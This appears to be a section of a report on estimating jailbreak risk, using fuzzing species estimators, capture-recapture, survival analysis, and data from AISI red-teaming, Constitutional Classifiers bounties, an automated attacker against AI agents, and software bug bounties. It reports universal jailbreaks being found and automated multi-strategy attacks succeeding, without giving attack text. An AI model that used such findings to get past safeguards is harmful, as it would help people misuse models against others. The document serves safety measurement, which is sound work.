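In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the paper behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) replace the yes-or-no decision with a degree of similarity. Each of their candidate jailbreaks combines several techniques. Ignoring techniques common to every candidate, the score for a pair is the number of techniques the two share divided by the number that appear in either. It ranges from 0 when they share none to 1 when their techniques are the same.

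From these scores they calculate an effective number of distinct successes, in which each candidate's weight is its chance of passing their tests. For K successes of equal weight whose similarity is ρ in every pair, their formula simplifies to

effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If ten successful jailbreaks each use three techniques, and any two of the jailbreaks have two techniques in common, their similarity is one half and the ten count as about 1.8 distinct successes. Timm and colleagues divide ten by this number to get a redundancy factor of 5.5, then multiply the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by that factor. They reason that ten minor variations of one idea are a single vulnerability, and that a model is more exposed and cheaper to break when the ten jailbreaks take different approaches.

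This is a sensible way to count ideas, but it doesn't quite fit the attacker in their own cost model, who takes candidates in random order from a fixed pool. If ten candidates in a thousand work, this attacker needs the same number of tries on average whether or not the ten resemble one another. The correction suits an attacker who has to think of each idea unaided, or a developer who wants to know how much one patch will remove. Jailbreaks with similar ingredients don't necessarily exploit the same weakness, though, and two with no technique in common may exploit the same gap in a classifier, in which case one patch would stop both.

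### Fuzzing as the discovery of species

A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of test inputs and checks whether any makes the target software crash or misbehave. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a visit to a company whose fuzzer helped to certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided from experience when to stop.

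Böhme's alternative treats fuzzing like a survey of insects in a rain forest. Each test input is like an insect, and the behaviour it triggers in the program is like the insect's species, so the tester has something to count even when no input causes a crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) defines a species by the path an input takes through the code and by whether it crashes the program. If no input has caused a crash, every crashing species is still undiscovered, so the next input is at most as likely to cause a crash as it is to reveal a new species.

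A widely used fuzzer called AFL ran on an image-processing library for a week without crashing it. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths were singletons, each taken by only one input, which gives an estimated probability of about seven in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were only 95 singletons, and the estimate had fallen to about eight in ten million.

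The fuzzer's display showed the time since it had last found a new path, which proved a poor guide to how often it was still finding them. After 12 hours of fuzzing, the display read 18 minutes. After 24 hours it read 31 seconds, although discoveries had become about ten times rarer in between. Estimates based on that interval alone could swing by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. A developer who is reassured by a month without a new kind of jailbreak is relying on the same sort of measure.

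Chao's estimate of the number of paths was less steady than the unseen probability. Böhme's counts imply a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours, well above the week's final estimate of 5,408. After 24 hours, they imply about 5,200, fewer than the 5,392 paths AFL had found by the end of the week.

In Böhme's method, the estimate covers only attackers whose resources are similar to the assessor's or smaller and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. It also covers only flaws that the assessor's fuzzer can reach. In his example, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find a phone app flaw that appears only when the battery is low, however long it runs. The estimate also leaves out flaws that the checking software doesn't recognise when they occur.

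All three restrictions apply to jailbreak testing. Testers who write only in English don't sample bypasses in other languages, and a dangerous answer goes uncounted if the grader misses it. The restriction on resources is the hardest to check because the developer can't observe attackers' effort.

A developer whose testers found no bypass could imitate Böhme's method by sorting failed attempts into classes, for example by which safeguard stopped them and at what stage. The classes would have to be narrow enough that some were seen only once, since with a few broad classes the estimated probability of seeing a new one would soon be zero for any system. But narrow classes can make the estimate far too high as a measure of risk, because most new behaviour is harmless. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) compared the Good-Turing estimate with the actual chance of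 triggering a bug in four programs with real bugs. The estimate was too high for all four, with an average error ranging from about 120 to 3,600 times the true value. A bound that loose is safe, but it can't help much with a decision to release.

### Testers who learn as they go

The estimates assume that the chance of finding each kind stays the same throughout the test. The fuzzer AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps any input that reaches new code and generates variations of it. In an example from Böhme's *STADS* paper, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of a program's statements after ten minutes, and the species method predicted 71.7% after five more. The actual figure was 83.3%, because one discovery had led to many others.

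Böhme argued in 2018 that this adaptive bias shrinks as discoveries slow down, and in his preliminary tests the estimators still performed reasonably well. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the usual estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the remaining risk when the fuzzer learns from feedback. An engineer who trusted them might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the acceptable level of risk.

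They proposed new estimators for such fuzzers, and Lee and Böhme later tested two of them on a set of widely used programs. One discards the early part of the record, and its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average. The other makes a separate estimate for each input that the fuzzer starts from, and its estimates were too high by a factor of about 70 on average. Lee and Böhme's improved version reduced this to about 33. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but none of these methods gives a figure that a developer could accept as accurate.

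Human testers also learn as they go. Someone who gets half an answer from a model will try variations on whatever produced it, so the chance of finding a particular bypass rises during the campaign. An attacker can start from any of the testers' findings that are public. FAR.AI's 1,000 randomly assembled attacks come closer to the assumption that these chances stay constant, because each was drawn without regard to earlier results. They are a poor model of a determined attacker, who would learn from earlier attempts.

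Dependence between findings also distorts the estimate, upward or downward depending on who repeats whom. Suppose nine of the ten reports of the most common kind of bypass in the worked example came from testers who had read the tenth tester's post. Removing these copies leaves 31 findings, seven of them singletons, and raises the unseen probability from 15% to 23%.

The estimate can also be too high when new kinds arrive together. Lee and Böhme describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth input enters a new region and runs about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an "unseen probability" of more than 10, which is impossible. The quotient estimates how many new pieces the next input will run. To estimate the chance that it runs any, they adapt a method by Ma and Chao, which counts the inputs that contain at least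 one singleton. The example has three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, with a fuzzer that didn't learn from feedback, the typical error of this method was a fifth of the Good-Turing error.

The same correction would help when one tester submits several new bypasses. Suppose 20 testers filed the 40 reports, none of them reported the same kind twice, and the six singletons came from only two people. The next tester would then bring an estimated 6/20, or 0.3, new kinds on average, but the estimated chance of bringing any would be only 2/20, or 10%. A developer can calculate both figures if it records who filed each report.

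### A bound that holds on average

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the Good-Turing formula to reports from people instead of fuzzers. They treat each report from a trial version of some software as a draw from the population of future users, and each defect as a kind. The share of reports that describe a defect reported only once then estimates the chance that a user will meet a defect nobody has reported. They point out that these counts reflect how people actually use the software rather than the randomness of a fuzzer. For misuse risk, the counts would have to come from attackers, or from testers who search as attackers do.

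Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call their figure a conservative upper bound. It assumes that every singleton belongs to a vast set of kinds that each appear once and never again. They argue that this overstates the unseen probability, because some singletons belong to ordinary kinds that happened to turn up once. This is true on average, but may not be true of the one sample on which a release decision depends.

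Their simulation shows how much that matters. It uses 20 equally common defects, so the researchers know the true unseen probability in each run. Most readers would expect an upper bound to be at least as high as the true probability, and the third column of the table gives the share of runs in which the estimate is.

| Reports in the sample | Average estimate and average true value | Runs in which the estimate is at least the true value |
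|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% and 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% and 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% and 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0% and 0% (rounded) | 100% |

With 25 reports, the "upper bound" is too low in nearly half of all runs. A 95% upper limit, like the one in the rule of three, would be too low in at most 5%. The bound becomes reliable only when the sample includes almost everything, which is when the developer needs it least. The paper does call the estimate noisy and suggests adding a margin for sampling error.

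That margin is wide for a small campaign. In large samples, the standard error of the Good-Turing estimate is roughly √(singletons + 2 × doubletons) divided by the number of findings. For the 40 reports, this is √12/40, or about 9 percentage points, which gives the 15% estimate a 95% upper limit near 29%. That limit is rough, because 40 findings are few for this approximation.

Very small risks are even harder to estimate. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite a proof that no method can learn the unseen probability reliably without assumptions about how common the rarest kinds are. The proof concerns relative error, which is error as a proportion of the true value. An error of one percentage point hardly matters if the true value is 15%, but it makes the estimate useless if the true value is one in 10,000. The gravest misuses may require estimating probabilities that small.

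They also claim that the bound covers defects hidden behind other defects, because only users who get past the first defect can reach the second. This is true for the version under test. But once the developer repairs a common, well-known defect, the users it used to stop will reach whatever lies behind it, and the old singletons give no limit on what they will meet there. Attackers likewise move on when a patch blocks a familiar jailbreak, so a developer needs a fresh sample after each major repair.

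Neither this work nor Böhme's tests the estimator on jailbreak reports. The evidence comes from simulated defects and from fuzzing ordinary software, where samples can number in the hundreds of millions.

### Why the total can stay unknown

Some bypasses are easier to find than others, which limits what we can learn from the overlap between teams' findings. Suppose two equally good teams search for bypasses in each of three possible worlds. The first world has 12 kinds of bypass, and each team has a 50% chance of finding each kind. The second has 12 harder kinds, which each team has a 25% chance of finding, and four easier kinds, with a 75% chance. The third has 12 kinds with a 10% chance and eight with a 60% chance. The table gives the average results.

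| World | Total kinds | Found by one team only | Found by both | Found by neither | New kinds that a third team would find | New kinds that 20 more teams would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 kinds at 50% | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 12 at 25%, 4 at 75% | 16 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| 12 at 10%, 8 at 60% | 20 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 1.7 | 9.8 |

In all three worlds, each team finds six kinds on average, three of which the other team also finds. The capture-recapture estimate is therefore 6 × 6/3, or 12, in each world, although the true total may be 20. Even if each world had a thousand times as many kinds, the average size of the teams' lists and their overlap would still be the same in all three.

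More teams would tell these three worlds apart but wouldn't remove the general problem. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can predict practically the same observations from populations of very different sizes. Even a very large sample can't show which model is right. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data can't determine its value, however much there is.

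Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models*, found that the problem remains even if every individual's chance of capture is above some minimum, so individuals that are impossible to catch are not its only cause. Analysts can get a definite answer by assuming that the chances follow one particular family of curves, but a different family may fit equally well and give a different answer.

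Other statisticians have defended the models without removing this difficulty. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied to Link with a general criterion for when a model determines the population size. Commonly used families of distributions satisfy it, but the analyst still has to choose one. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, left the distribution of detection chances unspecified and showed that estimates from one standard method converge to the sharpest lower bound the data can support. For a developer, repeated findings can therefore establish a minimum number of undiscovered kinds of bypass, but not a maximum.

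How much this matters depends on the attackers. A third team like the first two would find 1.5 to 1.9 new kinds on average, depending on the world. The number of undiscovered kinds varies almost fourfold between worlds, but the extra ones are so hard to find that one more team would find few of them. Twenty more teams would find about three new kinds in the first world and almost ten in the third. The data are therefore useful for assessing attackers who make no more effort than the testers did, which is Böhme's condition again, and much less useful for assessing a larger or more persistent pool.

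Differences in skill are a separate problem, since the three worlds assume that a third team resembles the first two. If an attacker has an uncommon skill that makes a hard bypass easy, the testers' singletons can't be used to estimate that attacker's chances, because the attacker is drawing from a different distribution.

### Keeping the duplicates

All of these methods depend on records of how often independent people found the same thing, which many reporting systems discard. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that people usually file a defect only once in public archives, however many users encounter it, so they tested their estimator on simulated data. They recommend using automatically collected data, such as crash records that count how many users each defect affects.

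A bounty that rejects duplicates does the same damage. If the organiser of the 40-report campaign had kept only the first report of each kind, the record would contain 12 reports of 12 kinds, all singletons. The estimated unseen probability would rise from 15% to 100%, and Chao's estimate would rise from 18 kinds to 78. The record would no longer show that testers had found one kind ten times and another only once.

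A programme can lose information about repeated findings even if it never deletes a report. If it pays only the first finder, testers have no reason to report a bypass they suspect is already known. They may also avoid well-known methods, so their findings overlap less than those of people who search without regard to novelty. Patching a bypass immediately prevents others from rediscovering it, and also means that early and late testers attack different systems. Ecologists have methods for populations that change during a survey, but these also need repeated samples.

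A developer could preserve data on repeated findings by paying a small fee for each independent duplicate and recording who found the bypass, when, on which version of the system, and whether they had seen it elsewhere. Paying for duplicates would encourage people to share a bypass and claim it twice, so the developer would have to check for copying. It could also keep an unpatched copy of the system for testers while it repairs the public one. With records of duplicates, it could compare how often testers rediscover each other's bypasses with the rediscovery rates researchers have measured for vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

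## How much effort would a bypass take?

A record of findings doesn't show how long an attacker would have to search before finding a bypass. A developer can measure this with a method from penetration testing, which is to measure how much effort attackers need to breach a system and treat systems that take more effort as more secure.

### Effort instead of time

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) developed this idea by analogy with reliability engineering, which describes a machine by how long it runs before it fails. Official ratings then, such as those in the US government's "Orange Book", graded computer systems by the safeguards built into them. Nobody could tell from such a grade how well a system would withstand real attacks.

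Resistance to deliberate attacks should be measured by effort rather than time, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues proposed this measure, which combines the attacker's working time, money, skill and experience. It includes work done elsewhere, such as practice on a different system, and bribes, which take almost no time.

If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function R(x) gives the chance that the system withstands an effort of x:

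R(x) = P(E > x)

The hazard rate is the chance of a breach per unit of further effort, for an attacker who has had no success so far. In the simplest case it is a constant, λ, and then

R(x) = exp(−λx)

The effort needed for a breach follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λ, so an attacker who has already failed for 500 hours is no closer to success than one who starts today.

Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons to doubt that real attacks follow this pattern. One of their examples is an attacker who guesses passwords at random without repeating any. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right, but after 900 failures the next has a 1-in-100 chance. The attacker could also sell the list of wrong passwords to someone else, who would then need less effort. On the other hand, attackers give up a line of attack once they have exhausted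 it, and they may next try something that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start.

One breach can also make the next ones almost effortless, so Littlewood and colleagues defined E as the effort spent up to the first breach through a particular vulnerability. The same definition suits a universal jailbreak, which an attacker can reuse.

They recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, since only those would suffer enough breaches to study. Safeguards against weapons misuse need very high security, so they would suffer too few.

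### Students as attackers

In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) set up what they believed was the first experiment of its kind. They planned for 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year computer engineering students with a keen interest in computers. The target was a network of 22 Unix workstations with a shared file server, which other people kept using as normal. The students had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server.

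Olovsson and colleagues planted no vulnerabilities, because doing so might have made the data unrealistic. They chose students with similar expertise because they had no good way to convert skill into units of effort. Choosing similar students made the results easier to interpret, but it removed the differences between attackers that matter most for estimating the risk from an unknown pool. They described the experiment as a test of feasibility rather than a source of data for modelling.

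Based on further experiments, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) hypothesized in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* that an attack has a learning phase, a standard phase and an innovative phase. They expected few breaches while attackers were learning, many more in the standard phase, and few again once attackers had to invent something new. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), describes undergraduates attacking a distributed computer system and attributes any breach in the learning phase mostly to luck.

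In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, and Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the traditional mathematics of reliability might apply to security. This result is the main empirical support for a constant success rate, but it covers only this middle phase of attacks on an ordinary computer network. If a model's safeguards already block the well-known jailbreaks, an attacker has to innovate, and the experiments don't show that the success rate is constant while attackers are innovating.

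Later models added the chance that the defender notices the attack. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification* treats an intrusion as a series of phases, each of which takes the attacker time and may end in detection. For AI models, detection could mean an account ban. Suppose an attacker has a constant 0.1% chance per hour of finding a bypass and a constant 1% chance per hour of being banned. The attacker would find a bypass before the first ban only about 9% of the time. Without bans, an attacker who never gave up would eventually succeed. Bans protect less when a banned attacker can easily open another account.

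### Searches that end without success

Most testers stop before they find a bypass, but their hours are still evidence of how much effort one would take. Survival analysis can use this evidence. If a tester stops after 60 hours without a bypass, it treats that time as a censored observation, meaning that the tester would have needed more than 60 hours, but nobody knows how much more.

Suppose five testers attack a model. Two succeed, after 10 and 40 hours, and the other three stop without success after 20, 60 and 60 hours. Averaging the two successful times gives 25 hours, which is far too optimistic for an attacker because it ignores everyone who failed. The Kaplan–Meier method instead looks at who was still searching at the moment of each success:

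- At 10 hours, one of five testers succeeds, so the model withstands 10 hours with an estimated chance of 4/5.
- At 40 hours, one of the three remaining testers succeeds, so the chance of withstanding 40 hours is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%.

The estimated chance of finding a bypass within 40 hours is therefore 47%. The method doesn't require the curve to have a particular shape, but it gives no estimate beyond the longest search, which here is 60 hours.

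Censoring does not bias the estimate if testers stop for reasons unrelated to their prospects, for example because the programme ends. If they stop because they have run out of ideas, those who remain have better prospects, and the method overestimates how easily those who stopped would have succeeded. If a tester finds a bypass and keeps it secret, the search is recorded as a failure, and the method underestimates how easily a bypass can be found.

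With a constant success rate, the calculation is simpler. The estimated rate is the number of successes divided by all the hours worked, including those of testers who failed. If testers find three bypasses in 3,000 hours, the rate is 0.001 per hour, and the chance that an attacker succeeds within t hours is

1 − exp(−0.001t)

This gives 9.5% for 100 hours and 63% for 1,000 hours. The estimates rest on only three successes, so their 95% intervals are wide: 2% to 25% for 100 hours and 19% to 95% for 1,000 hours.

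### One test result, three kinds of attacker

Those intervals account for chance but not for the possibility that the success rate differs between people or changes during a search. Suppose that only one tester in ten can ever succeed, and that these testers succeed at ten times the average rate, or 0.01 per hour. If attackers are like the testers, a randomly chosen attacker has a 6.3% chance of succeeding within 100 hours and only a 10% chance within 1,000, because nine in ten will fail however long they try.

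Learning during a long attack has the opposite effect. Suppose instead that all attackers are equally skilled, and that their success rate rises in proportion to the hours already worked, reaching 0.001 per hour after 15 hours. An attacker then has a 28% chance of succeeding within 100 hours and is almost certain to succeed within 1,000.

The table compares what these assumptions predict for two testing programmes, each with up to 3,000 hours of work.

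| Assumption | Average successes, 100 testers for 30 hours each | Average successes, 10 testers for 300 hours each | Attacker's chance within 100 hours | Attacker's chance within 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant rate for everyone | 3.0 | 2.6 | 9.5% | 63% |
| One in ten can succeed, at ten times the rate | 2.6 | 1.0 | 6.3% | 10% |
| Rate rises with hours worked | 3.0 | 9.5 | 28% | almost 100% |

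If 100 testers worked for 30 hours each, the number of successes would not distinguish between the assumptions. The timing of the successes would help a little, since a rising rate produces three quarters of them in the second half of the test, but three successes are too few to show such a pattern. Ten testers working for 300 hours each would reveal much more about persistent attackers. A total such as "3,000 hours of red teaming" is therefore incomplete without the number of hours each tester worked.

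The second assumption is reassuring only about a single attacker. If 100 such attackers each work for 1,000 hours, at least one is almost certain to succeed.

Real testers probably differ in ability and also learn, so the two effects partly cancel out. But nobody has measured either effect for jailbreaks well enough to know which is stronger over several months.

### Minutes and hours at the AI Security Institute

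The best-known times for jailbreaks come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose specialists test safeguards in partnership with developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the biological misuse safeguards of two systems, but the two times it gives measure different kinds of work. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public vulnerability in the earlier system, while AISI's experts had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the later one, which took 7 hours. In Jonsson and Olovsson's terms, the later safeguards pushed the attack from the standard phase into the innovative one.

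The 10 minutes also leave out the work of discovering the public vulnerability. That work counts as effort under Littlewood and colleagues' definition, but an attacker who can look up the result doesn't have to repeat it. Likewise, a new jailbreak that takes 7 hours to develop could take the next attacker minutes to use if somebody publishes it.

The testers were a small group of specialists rather than a sample of possible attackers. AISI describes each figure as the time for "an expert red-teamer" and does not say how many people took part. If each time is a single draw from an exponential distribution, an observed ratio of about 40 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio of average times anywhere from barely above 1 to more than 1,500. The move from a public attack to a new one is better evidence of improvement than the exact ratio.

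Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the institute, called attack time "a pretty rough metric" in a talk. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about 5 hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. A single attack time for a model therefore means little unless the category of request is also given.

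A more capable model does not necessarily take longer to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, AISI found that scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. It attributed improvements in robustness mainly to the effort developers had put into their defences.

As of December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a developer shouldn't assume that a large share of experts like AISI's can never succeed. The experts also improve between tests. Davies said that each advance by defenders had led his team to build more sophisticated attacks. A comparison between years therefore reflects changes in both the safeguards and the testers. If the later testers were better, the time ratio understates how much the safeguards improved.

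### Four versions of Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic researchers published in January 2026, reports enough data on four systems to compare different measures of effort. The last-generation system screens requests and replies separately, while the exchange classifier checks each reply together with the request. The two-stage cascade uses a lightweight classifier to flag suspicious exchanges for a stronger one. The production-grade system replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe that monitors the model's internal activity.

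The researchers mainly count high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions. The table adds 95% intervals, calculated as if queries were independent.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
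| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 27 hours on average, for the four that answered all eight questions |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 100 hours, for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 33 hours on average, for all five |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 30 hours, for the only one |

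The production-grade system has the lowest rate, but all four intervals overlap. Even if it were as easy to break as the last-generation system, there would be about a 15% chance that testers would find so few of the two systems' 14 vulnerabilities in it. Queries are not really independent, so the evidence for the ranking is even weaker.

The measure corrects for unequal amounts of testing, which is why the researchers prefer it. But it counts a beginner's query the same as an expert's. It also makes a person who gets a result with ten queries after a day of thought look more dangerous than one who gets the same result with a thousand careless queries.

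Changes to the programme also affect the comparison. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their marking criteria, for practice. They also raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Practice material makes testers more effective, but the lower rewards give them less reason to submit an attack that answers six questions. Such an attack would still count as a high-risk vulnerability.

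The paper also compares the four systems by minimum time to discovery, which is highest for the production-grade system, at 30 hours. The minimum falls as testers make more discoveries, even if nothing else changes. If discovery times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the expected minimum is 30 hours for one discovery and 2.3 hours for 13. A system that received less testing can therefore look stronger by this measure. The researchers acknowledge that the volume of testing affects their other measures more than it affects the rate per query.

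Discovery times also exclude the time spent by testers who failed. The one successful attack took 30 hours, but the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system. At a constant rate of one success per 1,736 hours, an attacker would have a 5.6% chance of finding a high-risk vulnerability within 100 hours and a 44% chance within 1,000. No tester found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. The 95% upper limit on the chance of finding one is 16% within 100 hours and 82% within 1,000.

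The two times were also measured differently. Testers reported their own development time, while the researchers estimated the total from usage logs, as in the first programme. If the logs missed some of the work, the true total is higher than 1,736 hours and the success rate is lower.

A more serious limit is that more than half a million queries from the bounty testers didn't show what a stronger group could do. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail, but according to a footnote on the two-stage cascade, expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't give the number of hours the experts spent, so their success can't be included in the same calculation.

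The time also depends on what counts as success. In the researchers' tests, one jailbreak reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult but harmless science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. An attacker who needs reliable answers may have to keep searching after finding a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards. AISI says its universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so its times are for finding jailbreaks that also keep the answers accurate.

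### Discovery curves for AI agents

Automated attacks can produce many more search times. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun et al., 2026) applied survival analysis to AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out tasks. The study used 176 harmful requests, with four versions of each of 44 scenarios. For each request, an automated attacker tried up to ten strategies, with up to ten conversational turns per strategy, and stopped at the first success. If all ten strategies failed, the request counted as a censored observation.

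The discovery curve D(s) shows the share of requests for which the attacker succeeded within s strategies. To compare whole curves, Talokar and colleagues add up their heights:

Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

The score ranges from 0, if no strategy succeeds, to 10, if the first strategy always succeeds. Suppose an attacker eventually succeeds on half of the requests for each of two models. The first model scores 5 if every success comes with the first strategy, while the second scores 0.5 if every success comes with the tenth. An ordinary success rate would be 50% for both models and would not show the difference in effort.

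Of the five models tested, Qwen3-Next was the easiest to misuse by this measure, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attacker eventually succeeded on 83% to 87% of requests with Qwen3-Next and on 26% to 32% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on whether the request named the tools to use.

The framework can also test what makes a search faster. A Cox model estimates a hazard ratio, which compares the chance of a first success at each step under two conditions. Talokar and colleagues used it to compare attacks in six other languages with attacks in English on three models. The hazard was clearly higher than in English in three of the 18 comparisons and clearly lower in two. A developer could use this method to estimate how much a tester's experience or tools speed up the search for a bypass, if it also records the hours of testers who fail.

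The measure is a limited guide to human attackers. It counts strategies, but one strategy may take a single turn and another ten. The four versions of each scenario are also closely related, so the 176 requests provide less evidence than 176 unrelated ones would. The curves describe one automated attacker, whose strategies and messages came from models that the researchers chose. A person with a better idea, or a later model in the same role, could produce a much steeper curve.

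### From small budgets to large ones

A developer has the resources to observe only the beginning of the curve, but the attackers it fears most may make many more attempts. The obvious solution is to fit a simple formula to the results for small budgets and extrapolate. One popular choice is a power law, in which each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the share of requests still unanswered by the same factor.

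Two studies suggest that such shortcuts are unreliable. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that success over repeated attempts on small open models doesn't follow a clean power law, because the exponent changes as the number of attempts grows. A five-parameter statistical model did, however, extrapolate from 100 attempts to 10,000. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that the share of single attempts a defence blocks doesn't predict how well it resists an attacker who can keep trying.

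A made-up example shows how the second result can arise. One defence blocks 99.5% of attempts on every harmful request. Another blocks only 95% of attempts overall, but all its failures fall on one request in ten, where half of the attempts succeed. After one attempt per request, the attacker has an answer to 0.5% of requests under the first defence and 5% under the second. After 100 attempts per request, those figures are about 39% and 10%.

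Long searches by people are harder to extrapolate than repeated automated attempts, because people change their methods as they go. Active testers in the first Constitutional Classifiers programme averaged well under 50 hours each, which is too short to show whether the success rate rises or falls over several hundred hours. A claim about an attacker who works full-time for three months therefore needs at least some testers who work that long.

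## Do bug bounty hunters find what attackers would find?

Few developers can pay many people to search for three months, but a bug bounty can attract hundreds of hunters and pay only those who succeed. Software companies have run bounties since Netscape launched one in 1995, and their records show when hunters leave a program, how often two people find the same flaw and, in a few cases, which flaws attackers used. Because they cover flaws in code rather than jailbreaks, they are better evidence about how people search than about how many jailbreaks a model has.

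### Why reports slow down

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne, which also hosts Anthropic's bounty, using data on rewards up to February 2016. A typical programme received a burst of reports within weeks of launch. Weekly reports then fell roughly as t^−0.4, with t measured from launch, so a programme would receive about a quarter as many in week 32 as in week 1. Individual programmes varied a lot. Twitter received reports at an almost constant rate, and reports to the social network VKontakte peaked months after the start.

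With such a decline, the total number of reported bugs keeps growing without levelling off, so the decline is not a sign that few bugs remain. If weekly reports fall as t^−0.4, the total grows as t^0.6, which means it rises by about 50% each time the programme doubles in age.

To explain the pattern, Maillart and colleagues modelled a single hunter in a single programme. After each find, the hunter's chance of making another shrinks by a constant factor β:

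P(k+1) = β × P(k), with β below 1

If β is one half, a hunter who has found one bug has a 50% chance of finding a second and a 25% chance of reaching a third. This assumes that β is the same after every find, which doesn't quite fit the records. The frequency of a hunter's k-th find in a programme fell as k^−1.85. By that curve, second finds were 28% as common as first finds, but eleventh finds were 84% as common as tenth finds. Hunters who had found ten bugs tended to keep going, as one would expect if a few are much more skilled or persistent than the rest. Those few are probably the best guide to the attacker a developer fears most.

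Within a single programme, rewards rose with successive finds, but not fast enough to offset the falling chance of success. By the paper's estimates, the expected payoff from a hunter's k-th find fell as k^−0.45 within one programme but rose as k^0.19 for hunters who worked across many, so hunters had a financial reason to move to other programmes. In the simplest regression, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing programme.

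Reports to a bug bounty can fall because hunters have left, even if bugs are no scarcer. Suppose 200 hunters send 100 reports in the first month, and 25 reports arrive in the sixth. If all 200 are still searching, each finds bugs a quarter as often as before, and the product has probably become harder to break. If only 50 remain, each finds as many bugs as at the start, so the drop in reports is no sign that the product has improved.

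A developer can tell these cases apart only if it records how many people are searching and for how long. Maillart and colleagues had no data on hours. Even the number of bugs found per remaining hunter could be misleading, because the most skilled hunters may be the first to leave for a new programme. The data also include only rewarded reports, so a hunter who finds a bug that someone else has already reported appears to have found nothing.

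The number of bugs a programme found grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of hunters. Twice as many hunters therefore found about 2.14 times as many bugs, even though each newcomer has more earlier finds to duplicate. Maillart and colleagues see this as support for a theory that every tester has a different mix of skills and habits, and so finds bugs that others would miss. Products with many bugs probably also attract more hunters, which may explain some of the effect.

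If the theory is right, an attacker with an unusual background may find a way in that several hundred hunters missed, just as one more hunter might have.

### What outsiders, staff and attackers found in two browsers

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) contains the largest comparison of these groups. It covers 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outside hunters sent 12,221 of the Chromium reports and 1,837 of the Firefox reports. The rest came from inside the two organisations.

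Both browsers have stable releases for ordinary users and development releases that mainly testers use. The table shows how often, in each kind of release, a second person reported a vulnerability that somebody had already found.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities that someone else rediscovered | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
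| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days from first report to fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

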